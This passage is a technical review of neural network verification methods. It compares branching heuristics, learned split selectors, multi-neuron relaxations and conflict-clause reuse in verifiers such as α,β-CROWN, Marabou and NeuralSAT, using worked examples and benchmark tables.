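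The average times are harder to interpret because they cover only solved problems. With lookahead, pseudo-impact's average on the computer-systems networks rose from 150 to 238 seconds, but it also solved 12 more problems. If those were hard, they could have raised the average even if lookahead sped up all the others.

None of these results shows that the gain comes from the second level. Neither of the original heuristics makes any trial splits, so the gain could come from trying splits at all. The paper also tests different depths, but the labels in that test don't match the stated depth of two, so it can't show whether the second level helps.

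### Results in α,β-CROWN

In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB, which already tries one level of splits. They used lookahead for the first five rounds of branch and bound and FSB after that. The following results cover only true properties that the verifier could not prove without splitting.

| Network | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | Average time with FSB | Average time with lookahead | Reduction |
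|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s | 16% |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s | 8% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s | 21% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s | 16% |
| CNN-A-Adv (digits) | 107 | 107 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s | 22% |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s | 13% |

The reductions in the last column are calculated from the average times. Davis and colleagues list speedups of 15% to 24%, but several of their percentages don't match the times beside them and may be in the wrong rows. The two smallest reductions are on the two networks where lookahead solved an additional property. If those properties took a long time to solve, the averages understate the speedup on the other properties.

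Lookahead was faster on every network, but it raised the total number of proved properties only from 411 to 413. Cutting a verifier's running time by a fifth will rarely let it prove additional properties, because the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of splits a proof needs.

Most of the saving seems to come from the first decision. On CNN-A-Mix, CNN-B-Adv and CNN-A-Adv, one round of lookahead saved 73% to 89% as much time as five rounds. Ten rounds were about as fast as five on the first two networks and slower on CNN-A-Adv (13.7 seconds against 11.5). This fits the argument that a good split matters most at the top of the search tree. It is weaker evidence that looking a second level ahead helps, because lookahead also replaces FSB's max-min rule with a different score, and Davis and colleagues did not test that score with only one level in α,β-CROWN.

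## Learned and adaptive choice of splits

FSB starts from scratch in every subproblem, although each subproblem usually resembles the previous one. Many users also verify dozens or thousands of properties of the same network. A verifier can therefore try to use earlier splits, or the point at which the current proof fails, to learn which of the remaining neurons to split.

Some of these methods use one neural network to choose which neurons to split when verifying another. This choice can't produce a false proof, because the smaller of the two bounds is valid for any split. A poor choice only adds subproblems. Even a complete verifier that picked neurons at random would eventually get the right answer.

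### A graph network that imitates strong branching

In 2019, heuristics for choosing which neuron to split either picked one at random or used a fixed formula. Lu and Kumar instead trained a *graph neural network*, a network that takes a graph as input, to predict which neuron strong branching would choose.

The graph is the network under verification, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. A hidden neuron's features are its bounds l and u, its bias, and its values in the solution of the LP that gave the current bound. The graph network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates these lists one layer at a time. A forward pass follows the order in which a verifier computes intermediate bounds. A backward pass then carries information from later layers to earlier ones, because a split also changes the relaxations of later neurons. After several rounds, a small network turns each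 neuron's list into a score, and the verifier splits the unstable neuron with the highest score. The update rules are the same for every hidden neuron, so the graph network can run on networks of any size.

The training labels came from strong branching, with splits rated by the average improvement m from the previous section. Many neurons have almost the same m, and ranking them against each other would help little in training the graph network. Lu and Kumar therefore sorted the neurons into a few classes by m and trained the network to score each neuron at least 1 higher than any neuron in a lower class.

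They generated the examples from 565 images. For a quarter of the properties that BaBSR could solve in time, they ran the whole search with strong branching. For the others, they made up to ten splits with a quick heuristic, labelled the resulting subproblem by strong branching, and repeated this until they had about 20 examples per property. This gave them examples from different stages of the search with much less computing time.

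If splitting the neuron chosen by the trained graph network improves the bounds by less than a set threshold, the verifier uses a quick heuristic for that decision instead. An online version also takes one small training step after each such failure, which raises the score of the heuristic's neuron relative to the one the graph network chose.

Lu and Kumar trained the selector on easy properties of one convolutional network. They tested it on easy, medium and hard properties of that network, then on a wider network and a deeper one. The three methods below differed only in their branching heuristic.

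| Properties | Time, BaBSR | Time, graph network | Time, online version | Subproblems, BaBSR | Subproblems, graph network | Subproblems, online version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 545 s | 273 s | 209 s | 579 | 286 | 253 |
| Medium | 1,370 s | 592 s | 556 s | 1,405 | 583 | 502 |
| Hard | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 1,369 s | 2,494 | 995 | 814 |
| Wider network | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 2,179 s | 843 | 387 | 354 |
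| Deeper network | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 2,220 s | 417 | 209 | 199 |

The graph network roughly halved both the time and the number of subproblems. On the wider network, however, it timed out on 12.7% of the properties, whereas BaBSR timed out on none. This comparison is unfair to the graph network, because the test set excluded properties on which BaBSR timed out. On the hard properties of the first network, where the test set included such cases, the graph network cut timeouts from 41% to 22%.

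A year later, Xu and colleagues beat this result on speed without improving the choice of splits. On the same deeper network, their fast GPU bounds with BaBSR's basic rule needed 1,439 subproblems on average, against 196 for the online graph network, but took 82 seconds instead of 1,846. On the wider network, they needed 137 times as many subproblems but less than a quarter of the time. The graph network still chose better splits, but each of its subproblems required solving an LP. Reducing the number of subproblems matters less when a verifier doesn't need to solve LPs. De Palma and colleagues then reported that FSB was "strongly competitive" with the learned selector and needed no training.

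Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, learned the bounds as well as the splits by adding a second graph network that proposes values for the Lagrange multipliers of the relaxed problem. As with β-CROWN's multipliers, any permitted values give a valid lower bound, so a bad prediction can loosen the bound or slow verification but cannot make the result unsound.

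### Reinforcement learning on repeated queries

Imitating strong branching can at best reproduce its choices, which are made by looking only one split ahead. *Reinforcement learning* instead uses the outcome of the whole search. A program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually estimates which action will bring the most reward in the long run. Swisa and Katz built such an agent into Marabou for users with many related queries about one network.

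The *state* describes the current subproblem. For each neuron, it contains the bounds l and u, the phase if known, and the scores from existing heuristics. It also contains the number of neurons without a known phase, the depth in the search tree, and the number of splits so far. An *action* is a neuron to split and the phase to explore first.

The natural penalty would be −1 for each split, but Swisa and Katz found that this did not lead to effective choices. They instead wait until the verifier has closed the whole subtree below a split, then assign

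R = −(splits made in the subtree) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of neurons without a known phase before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits the subtree could need. In the small network, k = 2 at the start. Splitting z1, and then z2 in the active subproblem, uses two of the three possible splits, so the first split gets a penalty of −2/3.

This scaling is meant to make penalties comparable at different depths, but it leaves very little signal near the top of the tree. With k = 50, a subtree that takes a million splits gets a penalty of about one billionth, which is practically indistinguishable from the penalty for one that takes ten. The agent can learn much more from the penalties near the bottom, where k is small.

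Training from scratch took too much computation and brought no gain, so the agent first learned from demonstrations. It trained for 5,000 splitting steps on choices made by existing heuristics, and for another 40,000 it also explored on its own. Training took about two hours. Swisa and Katz trained one agent for the original safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and another for robustness queries on a single ACAS Xu network, each on about 5% of the queries. The table compares the agents with three fixed rules. One of these, Polarity, prefers neurons whose ranges are most evenly balanced around zero. Timeouts count as one hour in the averages.

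| | Agent | Polarity | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: timeouts out of 170 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 63 |
| Safety: average time | 693 s | 771 s | 776 s | 1,347 s |
| Safety: average iterations | 838,987 | 795,487 | 779,218 | 1,183,587 |
| Robustness: timeouts out of 2,970 | 122 | 144 | 176 | 563 |
| Robustness: average time | 328 s | 349 s | 377 s | 750 s |
| Robustness: average iterations | 235,691 | 222,904 | 265,503 | 732,681 |

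The agents were fastest and solved the most queries in both tests. They took 10% and 6% less time than polarity, the fastest fixed rule. The larger savings reported by Swisa and Katz, up to 56%, are relative to pseudo-impact. The agents needed slightly more iterations of the solver's main loop than polarity did, but their iterations were shorter on average. The paper doesn't explain why. The gain comes mostly from hard queries, while on easy ones the agents performed about as well as the best fixed rule.

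All four methods used pseudo-impact's starting strategy for the first three splits. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means the agents never chose the splits at the top of the tree, where a good choice saves the most work.

### Training time and transfer

Davis and colleagues object that graph-network selectors require offline training and typically depend on the distribution of the training data. Compared with polarity, Swisa and Katz's safety agent saved 79 seconds per query, so it makes up for its two hours of training after about 92 queries. Their robustness agent saved about 20 seconds per query and needs about 350 queries. Training an agent is therefore not worthwhile for verifying a single property, but over 3,000 queries about one network, the robustness agent would save about 15 hours overall.

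Transfer is harder to judge. Lu and Kumar's selector worked on two larger networks without retraining, which is evidence against the objection. But all three networks classified the same kind of photograph, and Lu and Kumar state that they assume the data, the features and the bounding method stay the same. Assuming the same bounding method is a serious restriction because the selector's features include the solution of an LP, which bound propagation does not compute. A verifier that switched to bound propagation on GPUs would need different features and new training.

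Swisa and Katz's safety agent also handled networks it had not seen in training, since its training set of about nine queries covered at most about nine of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. But those networks are all the same size and do closely related jobs, and Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other architectures for future work.

Davis and colleagues suggest using a trained selector to shortlist neurons for lookahead rather than to make the final choice, though they didn't test this. Trial splits would then filter out many of the selector's mistakes, but it could still leave a good neuron off the list.

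### Pseudo-impact

Marabou's pseudo-impact rule learns during a single search and needs no prior training. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as part of a new way to look for counterexamples.

Marabou first finds a point in the relaxation with y ≤ 0. At that point, a neuron's output a may lie above its ReLU, and its error is

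min(a − z, a).

The first term is the distance from the active line a = z, and the second is the distance from the inactive line a = 0. If the errors of all neurons sum to zero, the point is a real counterexample. An LP solver can't minimise this sum directly, because the minimum of two terms is not linear. Marabou therefore picks one of the two terms for each neuron and minimises the resulting linear sum. It then switches the term of a randomly chosen neuron and solves the LP again. It always keeps a switch that lowers the total, and occasionally keeps one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

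Each switch shows how much the total depends on that neuron. If the total changes by Δ in either direction, Marabou updates the neuron's score to

PI = γ · (old PI) + (1 − γ) · Δ,

with γ = 0.5 in the experiments, so recent changes count most. When the search for a counterexample fails, Marabou splits the neuron with the highest score. A large change is useful in both directions, since a lower total brings a counterexample closer and a higher total brings a proof closer.

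In the small network, a point with y ≤ 0 needs neuron outputs that sum to at least 2.5.

| Term for z1 | Term for z2 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.5 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 2.5 |

Suppose Marabou starts with both terms active and switches z1 first. The total stays at 0.5, so the score of z1 stays at 0. It then switches z2, and the total rises to 2.5. With Δ = 2, the score of z2 becomes 1, and Marabou splits z2. If it had switched the neurons in the other order, it would have split z1. Either choice is fine here, but the example shows that the score depends on the random path as well as on the neuron. (None of the four totals is zero, which already proves the property. With n unstable neurons there would be 2ⁿ totals to check.)

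The scores are unreliable until Marabou has tried enough switches, so it uses a fixed rule for the first few levels of the tree, where good splits matter most.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 990 problems with a limit of one hour each. Marabou solved 463 without the new counterexample search. With the search and an older branching heuristic, which estimates how many bounds a split would tighten, it solved 711. Replacing that heuristic with pseudo-impact raised this to 730, so most of the improvement came from the search. The older heuristic was still better on some networks, and running both versions in parallel solved 742. The ACAS Xu results above are stronger evidence that pseudo-impact is not always the best choice. It timed out on 63 safety queries and BaBSR on 25, although Davis and colleagues describe pseudo-impact as the state of the art in Marabou.

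### Counterexample-guided branching

Li and colleagues choose splits using the current failed proof instead of a record of past choices. When bound propagation fails, the linear lower bound it produces on y in terms of the inputs is zero or negative somewhere in the box. This bound is lowest at a corner of the box, x\*, which the verifier can find from the signs of the coefficients. If the real network gives y > 0 at x\*, then x\* is a false counterexample, and the difference between the network's output and the bound must come from errors in the relaxation.

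The score of a neuron is its contribution to that difference through its upper line:

score = |A| · (upper line − ReLU, both at x\*) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

A is the accumulated weight on the neuron's output in the backward pass. The verifier has already computed A, so the score can be calculated without trial splits or an LP.

For the small network, bound propagation gives y ≥ 0.5 − x1. This bound is lowest along the edge x1 = 1, and the rule of Li and colleagues sets an input with coefficient 0 to its lower limit, so x\* = (1, −1). At this point, z1 = 0, where its upper line is 1 too high, and z2 = 2, where its upper line is exact. The scores are 1 and 0, so the verifier splits z1. In the subproblem where z1 is active, the lowest point is (1, 1). There z2 = 0 and its score is 1, and splitting it completes the proof. BaBSR gave both neurons a score of 1 at the start because it ignores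 where the proof fails.

The score ignores errors from lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce them without a split. Li and colleagues tested this choice by adding those errors to the score. On properties that both versions solved, the average number of subproblems rose from 578 to 43,855 on one network, from 227 to 1,334 on a wider one and from 9 to 976 on a deeper one.

Leaving out the lower lines can still hide the right split. Take neurons E and F from the previous section, which share the pre-activation x3, and let

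y = 0.05 − 0.2 · ReLU(x3) + 0.2 · ReLU(x3).

The true value is always 0.05, but the lower bound is −0.05 even with the best slope. The false counterexample lies at x3 = −1, where E's upper line is exact, so E scores 0. F also scores 0 because its weight is positive. However, splitting E would prove the property.

Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB.

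| Network | Subproblems, BaBSR | Subproblems, counterexample-guided | Subproblems, FSB | Time, BaBSR | Time, counterexample-guided | Time, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Photographs, wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 19.6 s |
| Photographs, base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 26.1 s |
| Digits | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 s | 9.6 s | 8.4 s |

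A few hard properties dominate these averages. On the wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the properties, yet its average was worse. FSB needed the fewest subproblems on all four networks and was fastest on three, so trial splits still save more time than they take on most of these benchmarks.

The false counterexample explains only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at x\*, the average on the deep network rose only from 8 to 11 subproblems, still far below BaBSR's 1,699. On the wide network it rose from 52,884 to 79,847, so the location mattered more there. Replacing A with the ordinary gradient of the real network had a much larger effect, and the deep network then needed about 311,000 subproblems. The ordinary gradient is zero for any neuron that is inactive at x\*, even if that neuron's relaxation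 makes the proof fail.

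## Merging the cases into one tighter bound

A verifier has to keep working on every subproblem that a split leaves open, however well it chooses its splits. It can avoid this by examining both cases of a neuron, combining the results into one fact that holds for every input in the region, and then dropping the cases. This tightens the relaxation of the original problem without leaving a tree of subproblems to solve.

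The simplest fact of this kind is a new pair of limits on a hidden neuron. The verifier bounds that neuron's pre-activation separately in each case of another neuron's split, then keeps the smaller lower limit and the larger upper limit. If the range is [−1, 3] in one case and [0.5, 4] in the other, the merged range is [−1, 4]. The merged range is valid because every input belongs to at least one case.

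For example, neurons E and F share the pre-activation x3. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation 0.05 − 0.2 · ReLU(x3) + 0.2 · ReLU(x3), with one ReLU term from E and the other from F. The triangles of E and F give it the range [−0.05, 0.15], so it appears unstable. After splitting E, the two terms cancel in both cases. The pre-activation is then 0.05, so the neuron is always active.

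### Fixing a phase for every input

Davis and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let an unstable neuron have the limits l and u, and let a trial split of another neuron give it the limits l₀ and u₀ in the inactive case and l₁ and u₁ in the active case. Then

l_new = min(l₀, l₁) ≥ l and u_new = max(u₀, u₁) ≤ u.

If l_new ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input, and if u_new ≤ 0, it is inactive for every input. (The paper's proof sketch swaps the minimum and the maximum, but the theorem has them the right way round.)

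In the small network, let y be the pre-activation of a neuron G in a later layer. Its range is [−0.5, 2.5] before any splitting. Splitting z1 alone leaves the lower limit at −0.5, so the verifier also splits z2 in the case where z1 is active.

| Case | Lower limit on y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 2.5 |

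G is therefore always active and never needs a split. The verifier bounds three cases once, and the result holds in every later subproblem. Without this result, the verifier might have to repeat the same analysis in many branches of the tree.

Lookahead branching gets these limits with almost no extra computation, since it already simulates the splits to choose a neuron. It merges the cases of each candidate neuron by keeping the loosest limits. It can then keep the tightest merged limits across candidates, because each candidate's merged limits hold for every input.

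Davis and colleagues tested phase fixing in Marabou on two benchmarks, and it did not change how many problems lookahead with BaBSR solved on either. On one of them, the networks used in computer systems, it cut the average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds. BaBSR without lookahead took 127.1 seconds there, so the simulated splits saved time on this benchmark only because of the phases they fixed.

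Davis and colleagues do not use phase fixing with CROWN or α-CROWN, where tighter intermediate bounds can loosen later ones, so the theorem's two inequalities can fail. For example, if plain bound propagation drops the split constraints in the table above, the upper limit on y rises to 4.5 in the last two cases. Davis and colleagues also call phase fixing unsound with these methods, but that seems too strong. The merged limits are valid however the verifier computes them, and the verifier can always keep the old limit where it is tighter.

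Fixing a neuron to its correct phase can still make the output bound worse. Suppose the network's output is ReLU(y). While the verifier treats G as unstable, G's lower line can have slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. Once G is fixed as active, the verifier replaces ReLU(y) with y and substitutes back to the inputs, and the loose triangles of z1 and z2 give a lower bound of −0.5 again. An LP avoids this by including y ≥ 0.5 as a constraint. A multiplier like those in β-CROWN could enforce the same constraint during bound propagation.

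### Small mixed-integer programs for hidden neurons

A MIP solver merges the cases internally. The verifier encodes the network only up to the chosen hidden neuron, assigns a binary variable to each earlier unstable neuron, and minimises and maximises the chosen neuron's pre-activation. Each result covers all the cases. For G, the minimum is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.5.

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) built this into a verifier called RefineZono. It first computes limits with a fast method, then tightens some of them with mixed-integer programs and others with linear programs, using a heuristic to select the neurons. RefineZono took 14 minutes for images on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, while a competing method did not finish within several days.

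ERAN's RefinePoly mode applies the same refinement to bounds from DeepPoly, a bound propagation method whose bounds are equivalent to CROWN's. ETH Zurich, which develops ERAN, sets a default time limit of one second per optimization problem and recommends ten seconds for fully connected networks. A solver that stops early can still return a valid but looser bound. With two problems per neuron, a layer of 200 unstable neurons could take up to 4,000 seconds of solver time at the recommended setting, though the solver can work on several neurons in parallel. The time limits also make the results depend on processor speed. ETH Zurich says ERAN's guarantee against rounding errors doesn't extend to the LP and MIP solvers.

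Depth is a more serious obstacle because a neuron in a later layer has more unstable neurons before it. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) used LPs to tighten limits in every layer of its fully connected networks, but used mixed-integer programs only in the second hidden layer because they did not scale to more layers.

### Describing several neurons jointly

The ranges of z1 and z2 are already exact, so better limits can't tighten their triangles. A *multi-neuron relaxation* instead adds inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once, and case analysis is one way to find them.

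Let a1 and a2 be the outputs of the two neurons. The quantity a1 + a2 − x1 has a simple form in each combination of phases.

| Active neurons | a1 + a2 − x1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −x1 | 1 |
| z1 only | x2 | 1 |
| z2 only | −x2 | 1 |
| Both | x1 | 1 |

Merging the four cases gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1, the joint inequality that proves y ≥ 0.5.

Here we knew which combination of outputs to bound. PRIMA, the method of Müller and colleagues, also has to find the combinations:

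1. It arranges the unstable neurons of a layer in small overlapping groups, usually of three.
2. For each group, it encloses the possible combinations of pre-activations in a simple shape with up to 26 sides.
3. It cuts this shape at zero for each neuron, which gives up to eight pieces. In each piece every ReLU is linear, so the outputs are exact.
4. It rejoins the pieces in pairs, each time computing a convex shape that contains both.
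5. It adds the sides of the final shape to the LP as inequalities.

The paper's own worked example is almost the small network, except that one pre-activation stops at 1.2, and it produces the same joint inequality.

Step 4 takes the most work. Computing the smallest convex shape exactly takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs, but PRIMA computes a slightly larger shape in less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found it best to spend the time saved on many small groups instead of a few large ones.

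The table compares PRIMA with kPoly on the first 1,000 test images of handwritten digits. kPoly is an earlier verifier that computes the shapes exactly and can therefore handle fewer groups. The last column gives the maximum number of images that could be proved robust.

| Hidden layers | Proved by kPoly | Time per image | Proved by PRIMA | Time per image | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
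| 5 of 100 neurons | 441 | 307 s | 510 | 159 s | 842 |
| 8 of 100 | 369 | 171 s | 428 | 301 s | 820 |
| 5 of 200 | 574 | 187 s | 690 | 224 s | 901 |
| 8 of 200 | 506 | 464 s | 624 | 395 s | 911 |

On the first network, fast methods such as DeepPoly verified only about 16% of the images. PRIMA verified 51%, but its runs also used linear and mixed-integer programs to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, so the joint inequalities alone don't explain the improvement.

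A much smaller relaxation doesn't prove proportionally more regions. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that relaxing ReLUs in groups of three gave a result seven orders of magnitude smaller than DeepPoly's in one comparison and nine in another. Yet on one network, the number of proved regions rose only from 316 with RefineZono to 506.

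Joint inequalities can't fully replace splitting. In a network with one hidden layer, a joint relaxation of the whole layer would give the exact minimum, because a linear output reaches its minimum at a corner of the relaxation's convex shape, and every corner is a real behaviour of the network. But the shape also contains points between the cases that no network input produces, and the verifier must treat those points as possible inputs to a second hidden layer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete in general. They become complete if the verifier divides the input region into suitable convex parts or adds specially designed ReLU neurons to the network.

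### Joint inequalities inside branch and bound

MN-BaB, the verifier introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses PRIMA's inequalities in bound propagation. Each inequality gets a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which works like the β of a split constraint. In the small network, a1 + a2 − 1 − x1 is never positive, so adding γ times this expression to y can't raise it:

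y ≥ 2.5 − a1 − a2 + γ(a1 + a2 − 1 − x1).

For γ between 0 and 1, substituting the upper lines gives 0.5 + γ − x1, whose minimum is γ − 0.5. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5, and the calculation doesn't need an LP solver.

The paper tests the inequalities on two residual networks that classify small colour photographs. The networks have the same architecture, but the second was trained in a way that made it easier to verify. Each percentage is a share of the first 100 test images.

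| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| No splits, no joint inequalities | 30% in 0.4 s | 58% in 0.7 s |
| No splits, joint inequalities | 39% in 13.2 s | 61% in 4.1 s |
| BaBSR, no joint inequalities | 42% in 247.1 s | 61% in 78.3 s |
| BaBSR, joint inequalities | 47% in 212.8 s | 63% in 65.5 s |
| MN-BaB's own branching, joint inequalities | 55% in 170.7 s | 67% in 37.8 s |
| Upper limit | 75% | 71% |

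On the second network, a verifier using joint inequalities and no splits verified as many images as BaBSR, which splits neurons but used no joint inequalities, in about a twentieth of the time. On the first network, it came within three percentage points of BaBSR's verification rate.

With splits, the inequalities reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach the same bound by two to three orders of magnitude. The average time fell by only about 15%, partly because each subproblem took longer to bound. Properties that neither version can prove also reach the time limit in both, which hides much of the difference. The full gain on the first network, from 42% to 55%, comes more from the branching heuristics than from the inequalities, although one of those heuristics needs the inequalities to compute its scores.

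### Joint inequalities for two or three neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, limits the extra work by jointly relaxing only two or three neurons. The verifier ranks the unstable neurons by how much they affect the output, using a score adapted from a branching heuristic for choosing which neurons to split. It then selects the top neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

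This method fixes the combinations of outputs in advance, unlike PRIMA. Each selected neuron gets a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients must be nonzero. This leaves 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the verifier computes a bound in every case and keeps the weakest, as in the table for a1 + a2 − x1. The inequality stays true even if the bound for a contradictory case is left loose.

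Marabou runs the method only before the first split and uses ordinary bound propagation afterwards. The tests used 344 robustness queries on small digit classifiers with several kinds of activation function. Each query had a time limit of almost four hours.

| First bounding step | Solved | Average time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint inequalities for two or three neurons | 301 | 619 s |
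| Joint inequalities for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

About two thirds of the gain over DeepPoly comes from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. The extra step made Marabou slower on many easy queries. The new version also uses linear programs to tighten its bounds after generating the inequalities, so the comparison with DeepPoly doesn't isolate the effect of the inequalities.

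On one network, relaxing nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, while the partial method solved 29, but it took an average of 6,485 seconds instead of 54. The version that relaxes nearly all neurons is the paper's own construction, and the paper doesn't compare the partial method with PRIMA itself.

### Refining the approximation without any cases

*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) tightens the bounds without splitting neurons into cases. Its verifier replaces each activation function with a polynomial, initially a straight line, plus an error term. If the proof fails, the verifier raises the degree of some polynomials and tries again.

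It chooses them much as a branching heuristic chooses a split. A neuron's score is its approximation error multiplied by its sensitivity, which is the size of the output's gradient at a random input from the region. Ladner and Althoff compared this product with five other rules, including error alone and sensitivity alone, on random networks with sigmoid activation, a smooth S-shaped function. On 60 networks with three to eight activation layers, the product gave the tightest result 52 times and error alone the other 8. This supports the principle behind BaBSR's and VeriNet's scores.

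Raising the degree for a whole layer usually worked better than raising it for single neurons, because the highest degree in a layer determines the size of the set's description. The method was up to a thousand times faster than a naive version that refined every neuron in every round.

Polynomials suit smooth activation functions better than ReLU, which has a corner at zero. For z in [−2, 2], the best parabola gives

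ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + z²/4 + 0.25.

Using this for both neurons of the small network raises the lower bound on y from −0.5 to 0 if the verifier minimises the resulting quadratic exactly. Case analysis raises the bound to 0.5 because it removes the corner completely.

Avoiding cases is most useful when a neural controller runs in a loop with a physical system, because a verifier that splits may have to continue every case through all later time steps. Ladner and Althoff tested their method on a controller that has to bring a quadrotor to a set altitude within five seconds. The proof failed with straight lines alone, but refining the first activation layer once let them complete it in 296 seconds. POLAR, the only other tool they knew of that could verify this benchmark, took 1,533 seconds.

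## Using one case to rule out others

Merging cases gives facts that hold for every input in the region. A proof of y > 0 can also use weaker facts, which need to hold only for counterexamples. When the verifier closes a subproblem, it proves such a fact, namely that no counterexample has that subproblem's combination of phases. Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of this, although the fact can save work elsewhere in the tree.

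### Conflict clauses

A *conflict* is a combination of neuron phases that no counterexample can have. The matching *conflict clause* requires at least one of those neurons to have the other phase. In the small network, the subproblem z1 ≤ 0 has a lower bound of 0.5, so "z1 is inactive" is a conflict and its clause is "z1 is active".

Suppose another network has the conflict "P inactive, Q active". The verifier can skip every subproblem that contains both phases. If P is inactive and Q is still undecided, it can also fix Q as inactive without splitting on it. This step is called *unit propagation*. It may leave another clause with only one undecided neuron, whose phase then follows in the same way.

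Planet's SAT solver already excluded combinations of phases like this, but Planet relied on slow LP bounds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combined conflict clauses with fast bound propagation in a verifier called NeuralSAT. On the small network it could proceed as follows:

1. It assumes that z1 is inactive. The bound is 0.5, so it stores the clause "z1 is active" and withdraws the assumption.
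2. The clause makes z1 active. The bound is −0.5, so the search continues.
3. It assumes that z2 is inactive, and the bound is 0.5. Since z1 was not an assumption, the new clause is just "z2 is active".
4. Both neurons are now active and the bound is 0.5. No assumption is left to withdraw, so the property holds.

These are the same three leaves as before, but larger networks can benefit more from learned clauses. For example, if the third and sixth assumptions alone lead to a contradiction, the learned clause contains only those two neurons. NeuralSAT then returns directly to the third assumption, and the clause immediately forces the neuron from the sixth assumption into its opposite phase.

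A clause that lists every phase on a path has no effect elsewhere in the same tree. Any other open subproblem left that path at some split by taking the opposite phase, so it already satisfies the clause. To be useful, the clause must be shorter than the path, or the verifier must search a different tree. NeuralSAT searches a different tree by restarting after, for example, 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It drops all its splits, keeps the clauses, and splits the neurons in a different order. On one hard benchmark, clauses and restarts together let it verify 53% more problems. That figure doesn't show how much each contributed, but Duong and colleagues argue that restarts alone would help little because nothing would carry over to the new search.

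*PICID* (2025) derives clauses from the proof that a subproblem contains no counterexample. Such a clause can omit any phase that the proof doesn't use. Some earlier attempts to find short clauses had to call an LP solver repeatedly.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Many tasks require a series of similar queries about one network, but most verifiers start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended Marabou to store conflicts and keep them from one query to the next. A SAT solver checks each new subproblem against the stored conflicts.

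A conflict remains valid in a new query if the old query included all of the new one's inputs and bad outputs. For example, "z1 inactive" is a conflict in the small network when both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and therefore also when they lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. It is not a conflict when they lie in [−1.5, 1.5], because at (1.5, −1.5) z1 is 0 and y is −0.5.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on two tasks where running time was the main measure. In the first, they searched for the largest perturbation that leaves a digit classifier's answer unchanged, trying larger and smaller perturbations in turn. Each query could reuse conflicts only from queries with larger perturbations. In the second, they checked certificates for a spacecraft docking controller. When one of these queries timed out, the verifier halved an input range and passed the conflicts on to both halves.

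| | Perturbation size | Docking certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without reuse | 315.6 s | 84.1 s |
| Average time with reuse | 233.5 s | 43.9 s |
| Speedup | 1.35× | 1.92× |
| Tasks solved without reuse | 160 of 1,000 | 489 of 491 |
| Tasks solved with reuse | 185 of 1,000 | 491 of 491 |
| Conflicts stored per task | 107.4 | 7.9 |
| Subproblems closed or phases fixed by them | 8.2 | 1.7 |

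The conflicts closed few subproblems and fixed few phases, but a conflict that applies near the top of a tree can remove a large part of it. The larger speedup came on the docking task, where each smaller query lies inside the one it came from and the work from a timed-out attempt would otherwise be wasted.

Reuse helped much less with explanations. The task was to find a small set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees a traffic sign's classification while all other pixels vary. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts to reuse. On those images, reuse reduced the average set from 849 to 844 pixels, although the verifier often reached small sets sooner.

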